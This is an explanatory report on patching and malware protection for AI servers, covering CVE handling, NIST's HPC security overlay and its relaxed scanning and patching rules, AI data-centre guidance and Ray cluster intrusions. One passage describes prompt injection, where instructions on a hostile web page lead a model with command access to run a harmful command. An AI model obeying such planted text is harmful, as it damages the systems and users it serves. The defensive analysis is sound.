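# Patching and malware protection for AI infrastructure

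## How patching and malware protection work, and what an AI system adds

Patching means replacing software that has a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can use) with a corrected version. Malware protection means finding and stopping hostile programs, however they arrived. Both are routine defences that were developed for office computers and web servers. Organisations that run AI models now have to extend these defences to servers full of GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and to the relatively new software that loads models and answers requests. These servers are attractive targets because they hold model files, users' prompts and keys to other services, and because an intruder can use their computing power.

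### From discovery to a verified fix

Early in 2026, an AI agent from the security firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling computers remotely. The flaw, now known as CVE-2026-1731, was unrelated to AI servers, but the steps after such a discovery are much the same for any software.

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the supplier in private. No single procedure binds everyone, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the common elements: notice to the supplier, an embargo while the supplier writes a fix, an agreed publication date and a public advisory. The advisory normally gives the affected versions, the fixed version and any temporary workaround for people who cannot upgrade immediately.

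An authorised organisation, often the supplier itself, also assigns the flaw a CVE, a public identifier that lets suppliers, scanning tools and administrators refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Insecure default settings should normally count too, but an assigning organisation may decide otherwise if the defaults are well documented and widely known. People can therefore dispute whether a product should get a CVE for shipping without a password when its documentation assumes that the operator will keep it on a private network.

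The flaw then receives a severity rating, the CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account or help from a user, and can do serious damage. The basic score does not account for where the software is installed, so the same flaw scores 9.8 on a server open to the internet and on a test machine in a closed network.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have a patch or other mitigation. CISA added the BeyondTrust flaw in February 2026. It also sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix the listed flaws, and the shortest deadline is now three days.

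The KEV catalog matters more as the number of CVEs grows. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that the security vendor VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally, CVE.ICU, was slightly lower at that point, and its figure for the whole of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI tools, and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. Google's threat researchers counted far fewer exploited flaws, with 141 disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. On either figure, most CVEs are never used in a known attack, which is why Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues for ranking patches by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as by severity.

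Some of the information for such a ranking has become harder to get. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) aimed to add a score and a list of affected products to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. It gave up that aim in April 2026 because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now adds details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitting organisation has already scored. Many scanning tools match installed software against these product lists, so they may miss a flaw in a small open-source project. Participants at a July 2026 meeting complained of related gaps in how CVE records identify products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

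*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), NIST's standard account, describes what an organisation does once an administrator knows that a flaw affects a machine. Before deploying a patch, the team ranks it against others, schedules it and obtains it. The team then confirms that the patch is authentic, since an attacker may have tampered with it, and tests it. Deployment often starts with a few machines, called canaries, whose failure would do little harm. If they keep working, the team installs the patch on the rest.

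A patch may not take effect as soon as its files are installed. A running program keeps its old code in memory until someone restarts it, and some patches require a reboot of the whole machine. Verification therefore means confirming that the fix is both installed and in effect. Souppaya and Scarfone add monitoring as a further stage, since a restored backup or a factory reset can bring the flaw back without anyone noticing. Monitoring may also help catch a malicious patch by revealing that the patched software has begun to behave oddly.

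Every stage takes time, which attackers can use to exploit the published flaw. Greig reported that Google's researchers saw one group exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The researchers think attackers may now use AI to compare the old and new versions of a product and work out what the patch fixed. Testing lowers the risk that a patch breaks something, but it also leaves the flaw open for longer. For emergencies, Souppaya and Scarfone suggest keeping the canary stage but cutting it to between a few minutes and a few hours, with the full rollout in the hours or days after.

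An organisation that cannot patch can switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the machine behind a firewall, hand the job to an outside provider, remove the software or accept the risk. Security staff call a substitute safeguard, such as the firewall, a compensating control. But only a patch or an upgrade removes the vulnerability and keeps all the software's functions.

### How malware detection works

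A patch fixes a known flaw. It does not stop an attacker who is already inside, uses an unreported flaw, or logs in with a stolen password. Separate tools detect malicious code, which the CVE system mostly does not cover. Under the CVE Program's rules, general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability, although a legitimate product that someone has turned malicious may qualify.

The oldest way to detect malware is by signature. An antivirus company obtains a sample of the malware and derives a signature from it, which is either a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file) or a pattern of bytes that recurs across variants. The scanner on each computer compares files with its list of signatures, usually when a program opens or saves them. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it works only if the scanner can read the file's contents and understands its format,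 and if the same malware has been seen before. Attackers defeat it by compressing or encrypting the code, altering it slightly for each victim, or running it in memory without saving a file.

Behaviour monitoring tracks what programs do. A web server that suddenly starts a command shell, downloads a program and connects to an unfamiliar address is suspicious even if no scanner recognises any of the files. A monitor has to record when each process starts, which files it touches and which connections it opens. On a Linux server, it gets these events from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also needs a baseline of normal activity, which can be hard to establish on a research cluster because staff install new packages and launch unfamiliar programs all day. GPU load is also hard to interpret there, because full load is normal for legitimate work but could also come from a cryptocurrency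 miner.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) combines these methods in one system. A program called an agent runs on each computer. It records events and sends them to a central service, which correlates them across many machines. An analyst can then trace an intrusion backwards, stop a process or cut a computer off from the network. The agent needs high privileges and uses some processor time, memory and bandwidth.

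What the agent can observe depends on where it runs. Containers are packaged programs that run in isolation from one another but share the host machine's kernel, so one agent on the host can watch them all. A customer who rents only the container cannot install such an agent. An agent in the operating system can observe little of the firmware beneath it. It can normally observe the programs that send work to a GPU, but not the code the GPU is executing. Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, which also blocks the operator's monitoring tools.

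### The layers of an AI system

A company that serves a language model to users runs a stack of software, and each layer has its own supplier and update routine. The table applies to a company that operates its own servers. Linux, the usual operating system, sits between the firmware and the driver and follows the ordinary patching cycle.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | Usual supplier | Who installs updates | What an update interrupts |
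|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the server, its GPUs and its network cards | Server and chip makers | Data-centre staff | Usually the whole machine |
| GPU driver | Passes work from programs to the GPU | NVIDIA, AMD | System administrators | Every program using that machine's GPUs |
| Container tools | Start packaged programs and connect them to the GPU | Open-source projects, NVIDIA | System administrators | Containers that have to restart |
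| Cluster scheduler | Chooses which machine runs which job | Projects such as Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray | Platform team | New jobs, and sometimes running ones |
| Inference engine | Loads the model and computes answers | Projects such as vLLM and SGLang | Platform team | One copy of the model, until it has reloaded |
| Gateway | Checks users' keys and routes requests to models | Projects such as LiteLLM | Platform team | All requests, unless a second copy is running |
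| Model files | Hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The model's developer, often through a public download site | The team that chose the model | The engine that has loaded them |

*Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online book on AI security, describes how cloud providers and customers usually divide responsibility for rented infrastructure. A customer who rents virtual machines with GPUs is responsible for almost everything above the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual ones. With managed Kubernetes, the provider maintains the scheduler's control software, while the customer looks after the workloads and the security of the machines that run them. With a fully managed model service, the provider patches the entire stack, and the customer is responsible only for securing its own prompts, outputs and connections.

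The layers also depend on one another. Each release of an inference engine works with particular versions of PyTorch, the library most models use. PyTorch works with particular versions of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and those need a recent enough driver. A team that wants a one-line security fix in the engine may therefore have to test and upgrade several other components.

When a user types a question into a company's chatbot, the application sends the text to the gateway, which checks the caller's key and spending limit, picks a model and forwards the request to one of several identical inference engines. The engine splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models process, and groups the request with other users' requests so that the GPU can handle them together. It then sends the GPU its calculations through the driver. The answer returns by the same route, one token at a time.

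The remaining layers did their work earlier. Firmware started the machine, the scheduler chose it, the container tools connected the engine to a GPU, and the engine read the model files from storage. Reading those files can be slow. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which a storage link running at 2 gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to deliver, and the engine needs further time for its own preparation. A restart can therefore take an engine out of service for minutes, compared with a second or two for a small web server.

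The gateway and the engine both process text written by outsiders, so anyone who can send a request may be able to exploit a flaw in either. The worst such flaws allow remote code execution, which means the attacker can run their own program on the server. That program could collect the keys to every connected model if it runs in the gateway, or read the weights and other users' prompts if it runs in the engine. It could also try to escape the container and reach the host machine through a second flaw in the driver or the container tools.

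Attackers can also get in through model files, without sending a request. Some formats, especially those that use Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the loading program executes. This weakness is called unsafe deserialization, which means turning stored bytes back into program objects in a way that lets the bytes run code. Opening such a file from an untrusted source is more like running a downloaded program than reading a document.

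### Software flaws and faults in model behaviour

An engineer can usually find the mistake behind a software flaw, correct it and check that the attack no longer works. When a cleverly worded prompt gets a chatbot to reveal how to make a weapon, the behaviour comes from the model's weights as a whole, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the model or put filters around it, and either may make the failure rarer without ruling it out.

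The people who run the CVE system have had to decide which side of this line AI problems fall on. NVIDIA argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong tool, because the real vulnerabilities lie in the frameworks and applications around it. NVIDIA publishes models itself and so has an interest in the answer, but minutes of the CVE Board record much the same opinion from the programme's working group on AI. That group drafted guidance covering both unsafe deserialization and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, draws a similar line, sorting the CVEs of 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve adversarial attacks on models.

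Prompt injection can involve both a weakness in the model and a flaw in the software around it. Suppose an application lets a model run commands on a server, and instructions on a hostile web page cause the model to run a harmful one. No patch will make the model immune to such instructions, but the application's developers can still remove the model's permission to run commands, which is an ordinary software fix.

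### Three meanings of "technically infeasible"

Organisations that leave a server unpatched or unmonitored often say the safeguard was technically infeasible. The phrase covers three situations, each with a different remedy.

Sometimes an operator cannot protect a system because no fix or tool exists. The supplier may not have finished the patch, or may have stopped supporting the product and will never release one. Malware could also be somewhere that no available product can inspect. The operator can then only isolate the system, replace it or accept the risk, and pressure to do better should fall on suppliers and researchers.

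Protection may instead be available but disruptive. Installing a patch may stop a service that people depend on, or a monitoring agent may slow the machine more than its owner will accept. A claim of this kind needs figures, such as the minutes of downtime or the percentage of performance lost. It also depends on what else the operator could have done. A company with spare servers can drain a server, letting it finish its current requests while new ones go elsewhere, and then restart it without any user noticing. This avoids the downtime, but the company has to pay for the spare GPUs.

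In the remaining situation, a practical fix was available, but nobody applied it. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that routine patching is often "postponed and neglected" because it lacks urgency and interrupts work. Skipping routine patches can then delay an emergency patch, which may depend on them.

The usual terms blur these distinctions. Souppaya and Scarfone use "unpatchable assets" for both products whose vendor supplies no patches and systems that must run without a break for long periods. This grouping makes sense for planning, because both need isolation in the meantime. It is less helpful for judging an excuse for not patching, since a patch for the uninterrupted system may have been available all along. The right description can also change with time. A flaw may be impossible to fix on the day it is disclosed, and possible but disruptive to fix a week later, when the patch appears.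 If the server is still vulnerable after the next planned outage, the operator has not done the fix.

### Ordinary cloud or a special case

Security specialists disagree about how often AI operators can fairly claim that a security measure is impossible or too expensive. One camp regards AI infrastructure as ordinary cloud infrastructure that needs ordinary discipline. *Infrastructure* argues that an inference endpoint corresponds to a web server, a model store to a container store, and a training pipeline to any other automated build process. Each needs the controls its counterpart already has: minimal privileges, separated networks, verified downloads, timely patches and useful logs. The chapter says, "The GPU doesn't change the threat model." In this view, treating AI as special is itself harmful because it excuses AI teams from reviews that every other team has to pass. This camp also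 holds that operators who delay patches because GPU time is scarce have miscalculated, since a break-in costs far more than a short outage or some extra capacity.

The chapter argues for that last claim but gives no figures. Souppaya and Scarfone make the more modest claim that an organisation can largely control the disruption from patching but has little control over disruption from an attack. They also recommend moving applications into containers, where replacing an old version with a new one causes little disruption.

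The opposing camp doubts that this last advantage carries over to AI infrastructure. Ordinary cloud practice relies on cheap, interchangeable servers that restart quickly, whereas a model server is expensive and slow to reload. A large training job may also link thousands of GPUs, so stopping one machine for a patch can halt the rest. NIST has relaxed some of its standard controls for such clusters. The camp also argues that standard antivirus products were not designed for model files of a hundred gigabytes or more, in formats that can hide executable code. Many inference engines and gateways are only a few years old, change quickly and come from small projects without the security staff of an established vendor, so the tested patches and clear advisories that a patching rule relies on may not exist.

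NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) states that vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to be harder to predict, identify and verify than those in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model, its training data or the underlying machine-learning infrastructure. Much of that description fits model behaviour better than it fits a bug in a driver. The profile is meant to supplement existing security frameworks, not replace them.

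Both sides accept that AI servers need patches and monitoring. They disagree about whether spare capacity and good habits can bring the cost down to what other cloud operators already pay, and about how much of an AI system existing tools can inspect. The answers may well differ by layer, because a gateway is much like any other web application, while GPU firmware has few close equivalents in an ordinary data centre.

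## NIST's security overlay for supercomputers and AI clusters

US federal agencies choose most of their computer safeguards from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security requirements. Each requirement, or control, has a code, such as SI-2 for the control on fixing flaws. SI stands for "system and information integrity". Many controls contain blanks that an organisation fills in, such as the number of days it allows for installing a patch. A companion volume groups the controls into three baselines, or starting sets, for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm.

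A control overlay adapts a baseline set of security controls to one kind of system. Its writers can add or remove controls, set values the baseline leaves open, change the wording, or explain how a control applies in that setting. NIST (2026), in an outline for a later set of overlays, describes them as a chance to build consensus on which controls suit very specific circumstances. An operator who adopts an overlay can point auditors to an agreed exception instead of arguing for one alone.

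SP 800-234 is NIST's overlay for high-performance computing (HPC), meaning supercomputers whose many servers, called nodes, work together on one calculation. Clusters that train AI models have a similar design. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), starts from the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds one on simultaneous logins, and comments on 60 of the resulting 288. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* describes a revision of SP 800-53 that dealt with patches and updates later in 2025, after the draft was published.

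The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page. Its abstract gives the same baseline as the draft and the same count of 60 adapted controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The wording may still have changed during a year of comments and revision, so an operator facing an audit needs the final text. Both versions have the same 17 authors, who come from NIST, national laboratories, the Defense Department, NASA and universities. None lists an AI developer or a large cloud company as an employer.

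The overlay divides a supercomputer into four zones, following the model in *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). Users log in and transfer data through the access zone. Administrators run the scheduler and their other tools in the management zone. The computing zone holds the nodes that do the calculations, and the data storage zone holds their large shared file systems. An operator can therefore keep a strict rule for the few management servers while relaxing it for thousands of compute nodes.

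### What the draft allows

The table covers the six controls that matter most for patching and malware protection.

| Control | Normal rule in SP 800-53 | What the 2025 draft allows | Safeguard in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-3, malicious code | Scan the system at set intervals, and scan files from outside as they arrive or open | Operators may adapt the rule zone by zone if it harms performance or the system's mission | Scanning of running processes, and malware protection on users' own computers |
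| SI-2, flaw remediation | Test patches, then install them within a period the organisation sets | Different timing for different zones | "Special handling" for long jobs, with no definition |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan for known flaws at set intervals and when new ones emerge | One node or disk image may stand for identical ones; shared file systems may go unscanned | Separate scanning policies for each zone |
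| SI-7, integrity checks | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information | Checks cover system software and firmware, but not users' own software or a whole file system | Users keep their software out of system-wide locations |
| CM-7(5), allowed software | Run only programs on an approved list | Users may run programs they wrote or brought with them | No special privileges for such programs, and separation between projects |
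| CM-3(2), testing changes | Test changes before completing them | The test system may be smaller than the real one | Tests that suit each zone's purpose |

These allowances differ in force. The draft's supplemental guidance for SI-3, RA-5, SI-7 and CM-7(5) changes how those controls apply. For SI-2 and CM-3(2), the draft contains only a discussion, which explains the controls without changing them. SI-2 never set a universal deadline for patches, so organisations could always choose a longer period for their compute nodes, and the draft mainly gives them reasons to do so. Agencies must still meet any deadline set by a separate order, and private companies use NIST's guidance voluntarily.

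### Scanning petabytes of storage

Guo and colleagues write that periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible and slow the storage down. They give no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the claim.

A hypothetical cluster holds 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and its storage can deliver 100 gigabytes a second. Reading everything once would take 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days, and jobs could read nothing during that time. If the operator set aside a tenth of the bandwidth for scanning, jobs could continue, but one pass would take 58 days. At that rate, the operator could not scan everything daily or weekly, however much it spent on scanning software.

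Scanning only what has changed is much easier. If users add or alter 1% of the data each day, the scanner has to read 500 terabytes, which takes about 14 hours with the reserved tenth of the bandwidth. But a file that looked clean in March may match a signature that the antivirus company adds in June, and only rescanning old files would find it. To catch such files, an operator could run the 58-day full scan continuously in the background, or limit it to file types that can carry code. The draft's reason is therefore a sound argument against frequent full scans, but it doesn't justify skipping scans entirely.

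Guo and colleagues also warn about duplicate scanning. If antivirus software on each of 1,000 nodes scans the same 50 petabytes of shared storage on its own schedule, the storage has to deliver all that data a thousand times. An easy solution is to exclude shared storage from the nodes' scans and have a few dedicated servers scan it instead.

NIST's security overlay favors real-time process scanning, which examines programs as they run instead of files at rest. This avoids the storage bottleneck but can slow jobs on a supercomputer. In a tightly coupled job, all the nodes regularly stop to exchange results, so each waits for the slowest. If a security agent briefly occupies the processor on one node of a 1,000-node job, it can delay the other 999. An operator would have to measure the slowdown with real jobs before claiming that it is too great. Some newer systems move part of the monitoring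 to a DPU, a separate processor on the network card.

The other substitute is malware protection on the computers from which people log in. Guo and colleagues reason that these machines fall under the organisation's policies, so data gets scanned before it reaches the cluster. That holds for files uploaded from an office laptop, but AI teams routinely download models and software packages from public websites directly to the cluster, bypassing the laptop and its scanner. An operator could close this gap by sending all such downloads through a server in the access zone that scans them.

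Two further allowances in the draft reduce what defenders can observe. Guo and colleagues suggest that an operator may inspect a copy of the incoming traffic while the original passes at full speed. This protects performance, but the inspection can raise an alarm only after the data has arrived. They also rank the zones by logging priority, with management first, access second, and storage and computing last. An operator who relaxes both scanning and logging in the computing zone will have little evidence if an intruder reaches it.

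### A 30-day job and a 14-day patch window

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for flexible patching. First, the operator may be waiting for a supplier to release a patch or build in fixes to third-party software, and needs a compensating control until then. Second, jobs may run longer than the patch window, so installing an available patch on time would mean stopping them.

Suppose a training job occupies a cluster for 30 days, and the organisation allows 14 days to install a serious patch. If a patch appears on day 3, it is due by day 17. An operator who waits for the job to end leaves the cluster vulnerable for 27 days, 13 of them past the deadline. If a patch is equally likely to appear on any day of the job, waiting would miss the deadline in 16 cases out of 30, or 53%. With a three-day deadline, the shortest that CISA now sets, the figure would be 90%.

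The operator can instead stop at a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, the training algorithm's internal values and the position in the training data. If saving takes 10 minutes, patching and rebooting two hours, testing one hour, and reloading 50 minutes, the job loses four hours out of 720, or about 0.6%. At $3 per GPU-hour, the stop costs $12,000. If a break-in would cost $5 million, stopping is worthwhile when waiting 27 days would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.24 percentage points.

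The result depends heavily on the inputs. For 100,000 GPUs, the same stop costs $1.2 million, although a cluster of that size probably also holds a more valuable model. A firewall may reduce the risk of waiting enough to change the result, particularly if outsiders cannot reach the flaw. Patching also carries risks, since a new driver or math library may slow the job or slightly change its numerical results partway through. A careful team might therefore fix the operating system immediately and leave the libraries until the job ends.

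Elsewhere in the same draft, Guo and colleagues weaken the case for waiting. They let operators decide whether to provide emergency power for the computing zone, because a job interrupted by a power cut can restart and still produce correct results. Such a job can also restart after a planned stop, which wastes less work because the operator saves a checkpoint first. They also mention that administrators can schedule maintenance, including rolling upgrades, through the same scheduler that runs users' jobs.

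Operators of AI clusters have even more practice at restarting. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a later NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes AI data centres where hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and where one failed node can set off a chain of failures that halts a run of several weeks. Developers of large models therefore need frequent checkpoints and quick recovery even if they never install a patch. The draft also describes dynamic replay. When a node fails during a training step, the surviving nodes recompute only the lost part, without going back to a checkpoint. An operator with that ability and some spare nodes could perhaps patch a few machines at a time, provided the job tolerates mixed software versions.

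The argument for waiting is stronger on a shared scientific supercomputer, where a job may belong to a visiting researcher whose program saves no checkpoints. Stopping that job would destroy weeks of the researcher's work. A company that trains its own model controls both the cluster and the training program, so it can require checkpoints from the start.

### Scanning one node on behalf of many

A vulnerability scan compares the versions and settings on a machine with a list of known flaws. Under RA-5, Guo and colleagues allow an operator with identical nodes to scan only one of them. Many supercomputers have diskless nodes, which load their operating system over the network from a shared image. For these, the operator can scan a single copy of the image. This misses few flaws, because a flaw in one copy is present in all of them.

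The shortcut works only if the nodes are identical. A diskless node keeps using the image it started with until someone reboots it. If an administrator patches the image on Monday and scans it on Tuesday, the scan will be clean even if hundreds of nodes running long jobs still have the old software in memory. Recording which image version each node started with would reveal the difference and take almost no computing power.

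Sampling is also unsuitable for finding malware. An intruder can change only one node, so a clean result from node 1 doesn't show that node 700 is clean. The draft permits sampling under vulnerability scanning but not under malicious code, so operators who also sample for malware go beyond the draft.

Ordinary scanning tools work on these machines. *Pragmatic Security Audits*, a Los Alamos paper by Stradling, describes a method developed while deploying a supercomputer with several zones and a cloud component. The team scanned it with industry-standard tools, ranked the results by risk and fixed the most threatening flaws first. Office networks use essentially the same ranking, based on exposure and exploitation. Supercomputer operators may need to look harder for the information behind it, because alerts about specialised HPC products may not circulate widely, according to Guo and colleagues,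 who advise operators to subscribe to each supplier's own channel.

### Users' software, integrity checks and small test systems

An approved list of programs is a powerful defence on an office computer because malware is not on the list, but people on a research cluster write and compile new programs all day, and Guo and colleagues consider it impractical to update the list each time. They propose limiting the damage instead, by running users' programs without special privileges, separating projects from one another, and keeping users out of the management and storage servers. The approved list still applies on the management servers, where only administrators work and the software changes slowly.

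This substitute limits what hostile code can reach but doesn't stop it from running. Malware in a Python package that a researcher installs can still read everything the researcher can, which at an AI company may include model weights and training data. The substitute therefore works better when each user account has access to less.

Guo and colleagues apply the same division to integrity checks, limiting them to system software, firmware and information and leaving out whatever users install or manage. They call regular checks of an entire parallel file system infeasible. A common check computes a hash of each file and compares it with a value recorded earlier to detect changes, which, like a malware scan, requires reading the whole file.

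This could leave an AI company's most valuable files unchecked. Model weights usually sit in the shared file system and belong to a research team, so an administrator could easily class them as user-managed and exclude them. Checking them would add only some processor time, because every server that loads a model already reads all of its weights and can compute the hash during that read. The hash will reveal any tampering after its value was first recorded, but not malware that was already in the file. During training, the program would have to record a new value with each checkpoint.

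Some faults appear only when thousands of nodes exchange data at once, but few organisations can afford a second supercomputer to test changes on. Guo and colleagues accept a smaller test system, or one without the same specialised hardware, and suggest different tests for each zone: performance for computing, logins for access, monitoring for management, and security and speed for storage. They name no substitute for a full-scale test. The canary method from the previous section, which patches a few real machines first, would partly fill the gap, but it also misses faults that appear only when the whole cluster is running.

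### What the draft on AI data centres adds

In the 2025 draft of the HPC overlay, the only guidance specific to GPUs is to clear one user's data from GPU memory before the next user gets access. SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discusses how AI data centres differ from supercomputers. It keeps the four zones but changes what happens inside them.

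The access zone of a supercomputer serves people who log in. In an AI data centre, it also contains the gateway to the models. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the access zone faces greater threats in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer, and they call for thorough monitoring of the gateway. They also call for more logging and anomaly detection in the management zone, whereas the HPC draft permits less logging where the volume hurts performance.

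Guo and Tomlinson also describe a conflict that affects malware scanning. When several customers share a data centre, the operator has to protect it from malicious code that a customer might bring. Customers want their data kept private, and model owners want to prevent anyone from copying or tampering with the weights. Confidential computing meets the customers' and model owners' demands by encrypting memory, but the operator's scanner then can't read that memory. Guo and Tomlinson recommend the technology without settling how an operator should then look for malware. The earlier HPC overlay set the problem aside, suggesting that systems with many separate customers may need their own overlay.

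Guo and Tomlinson give two reasons for faster patching. Firmware malware can survive a reinstalled operating system or a replaced disk, so a late fix may not remove an attacker who got in earlier. They also report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation has fallen sharply since 2018, although the draft gives the drop as "more than 1,000" without a unit. But they set no patch deadline and give no guidance on how to scan for malware. They intend the draft as groundwork and acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards.

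### Overlays for AI and RAND's security levels

NIST has a separate project to write overlays for AI systems. It began with an August 2025 concept paper that proposed overlays for five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that the project changed its name on 20 October 2026 from a title that said "Securing AI Systems". The change followed a 29 September executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". It did not alter documents already issued.

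NIST has written the overlays more slowly than it planned. In January 2026 it published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, and planned full drafts of that overlay and a general introduction by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June). In October the project's page still listed the January outline as its newest overlay document. NIST's *News & Updates* shows no draft AI overlay between 25 June and 22 October, though it lists the data-centre draft and a draft revision of storage security guidelines. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

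In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, including its ordinary rules on patches and malware, and adds to it. For RA-5, it proposes a vulnerability scan when a system is first deployed, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals. For a stricter form of SI-3, it proposes that the software taking in data should check for hidden system commands, much as web applications check form entries for database commands. An operator who used this overlay together with the HPC one would have extra duties under this overlay and exceptions under the HPC one, and the outline contains no rule for deciding between them.

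Other documents offer little help with that decision. The draft Cyber AI Profile, which NIST (2025) released on 16 December, organises its advice under the six functions of NIST's general framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the profile gives priorities and references but no specific instructions for achieving the outcomes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines SP 800-53 and other common standards for assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility that do not hold in AI data centres.

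In an older proposal, the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for companies that hold valuable models, based on the attackers a company should be able to stop. A company at the first level should be able to stop amateurs, at the second, professional criminals looking for easy targets, and at the third, organised crime groups and insiders. A company at the fourth level should be able to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and at the fifth, the operations those states care about most.

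The HPC overlay allows an operator to drop a scan because it slows the machine down, but under RAND's security levels the operator would first have to ask whether the attacker it hopes to stop could use the resulting gap. The overlay also builds on the moderate baseline, while a company that expects severe harm from the theft of its weights should start from the high one. RAND described its categories of attackers before AI agents were finding serious flaws in commercial software, so an amateur may now be able to carry out attacks that once required a professional.

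### Whether the reasons apply to inference servers

An inference server runs a trained model to answer users' requests. It may use the same GPUs as a training cluster, but several of the arguments for relaxing the controls do not apply to it.

Supercomputers and AI inference servers differ most clearly in when they can be patched. A supercomputer job may run for weeks, whereas a chatbot's answer usually takes seconds or minutes. An operator can therefore drain an inference server and restart it with the patch without interrupting a long calculation, though this requires spare capacity and a wait while the model reloads.

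Storage is also less of an obstacle for inference servers. Training reads large batches of data and writes frequent checkpoints, while an inference server mainly needs model files that change only when the company releases a new version. The company can scan and hash these files once on arrival, then check the hashes each time a server loads them. At 10 gigabytes a second, the bandwidth set aside for scanning in the storage example, reading a 140-gigabyte model takes 14 seconds, compared with 58 days for the 50-petabyte store. A scanner may still miss malicious code in a model file, but because of the file's format rather than its size.

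An approved list of software becomes practical again, because the server runs the same few programs every day and no researcher compiles new ones on it. The exception is a service that runs code for an AI agent. Guo and Tomlinson describe running such code in isolated workspaces, or sandboxes. Code in a sandbox is as unpredictable as a scientist's own programs, so the HPC draft's approach of removing privileges and separating projects suits sandboxes well.

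Realistic tests also cost less. One server, or a small group, can often hold a complete copy of the model, so one extra copy gives the company a test system identical to each unit in production. Very large models that spread across many servers reduce this saving. The permission to scan one machine on behalf of identical ones also applies to inference servers, since they commonly start from the same container image, but the company still needs to confirm that every server has restarted with the new image.

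Only a measurement under normal load can show whether a security agent seriously slows a server that answers requests with an AI model. The agent mainly uses the CPU, while the GPU does most of the model's work. But the CPU also prepares requests and sends work to the GPU, so an agent that occupies it could slow every answer from that server. A delay on one server would not slow the others, because separate copies of a model do not wait for one another as the nodes of a training job do.

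The assumption about users fits worst. Supercomputer users are usually identifiable researchers, and the organisation can require malware protection on their computers. The draft relies on that protection in place of scanning inside the cluster. A public AI service accepts text, images and files from strangers whose machines the operator knows nothing about, so it lacks this substitute, and its gateway and inference engine have to handle hostile input themselves.

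Guo and Tomlinson place training and inference in the same computing zone. If an operator applied the HPC overlay to that whole zone, inference servers would receive every exception written for month-long jobs. The operator would avoid this by limiting the exceptions to training nodes and keeping the ordinary controls on public-facing inference servers.

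## Ray and the detection of malware on GPU clusters

NIST's overlay lets operators relax malware scanning on compute nodes, partly because the organisation usually knows the people who use its supercomputer. Ray, an open-source program that runs AI work on many machines at once, has repeatedly let strangers run programs on such nodes. Attackers have been breaking into Ray clusters since about September 2023, often to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers who tracked these attacks recorded enough detail to judge which security tools could have detected them.

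### What Ray does with a submitted job

A Python program normally runs on one computer. Ray lets a developer mark the parts that can run elsewhere. It then sends them to machines in a cluster with free processors or GPUs and collects the results. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others. AI teams use Ray to train models, adjust them and serve them to users. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run.

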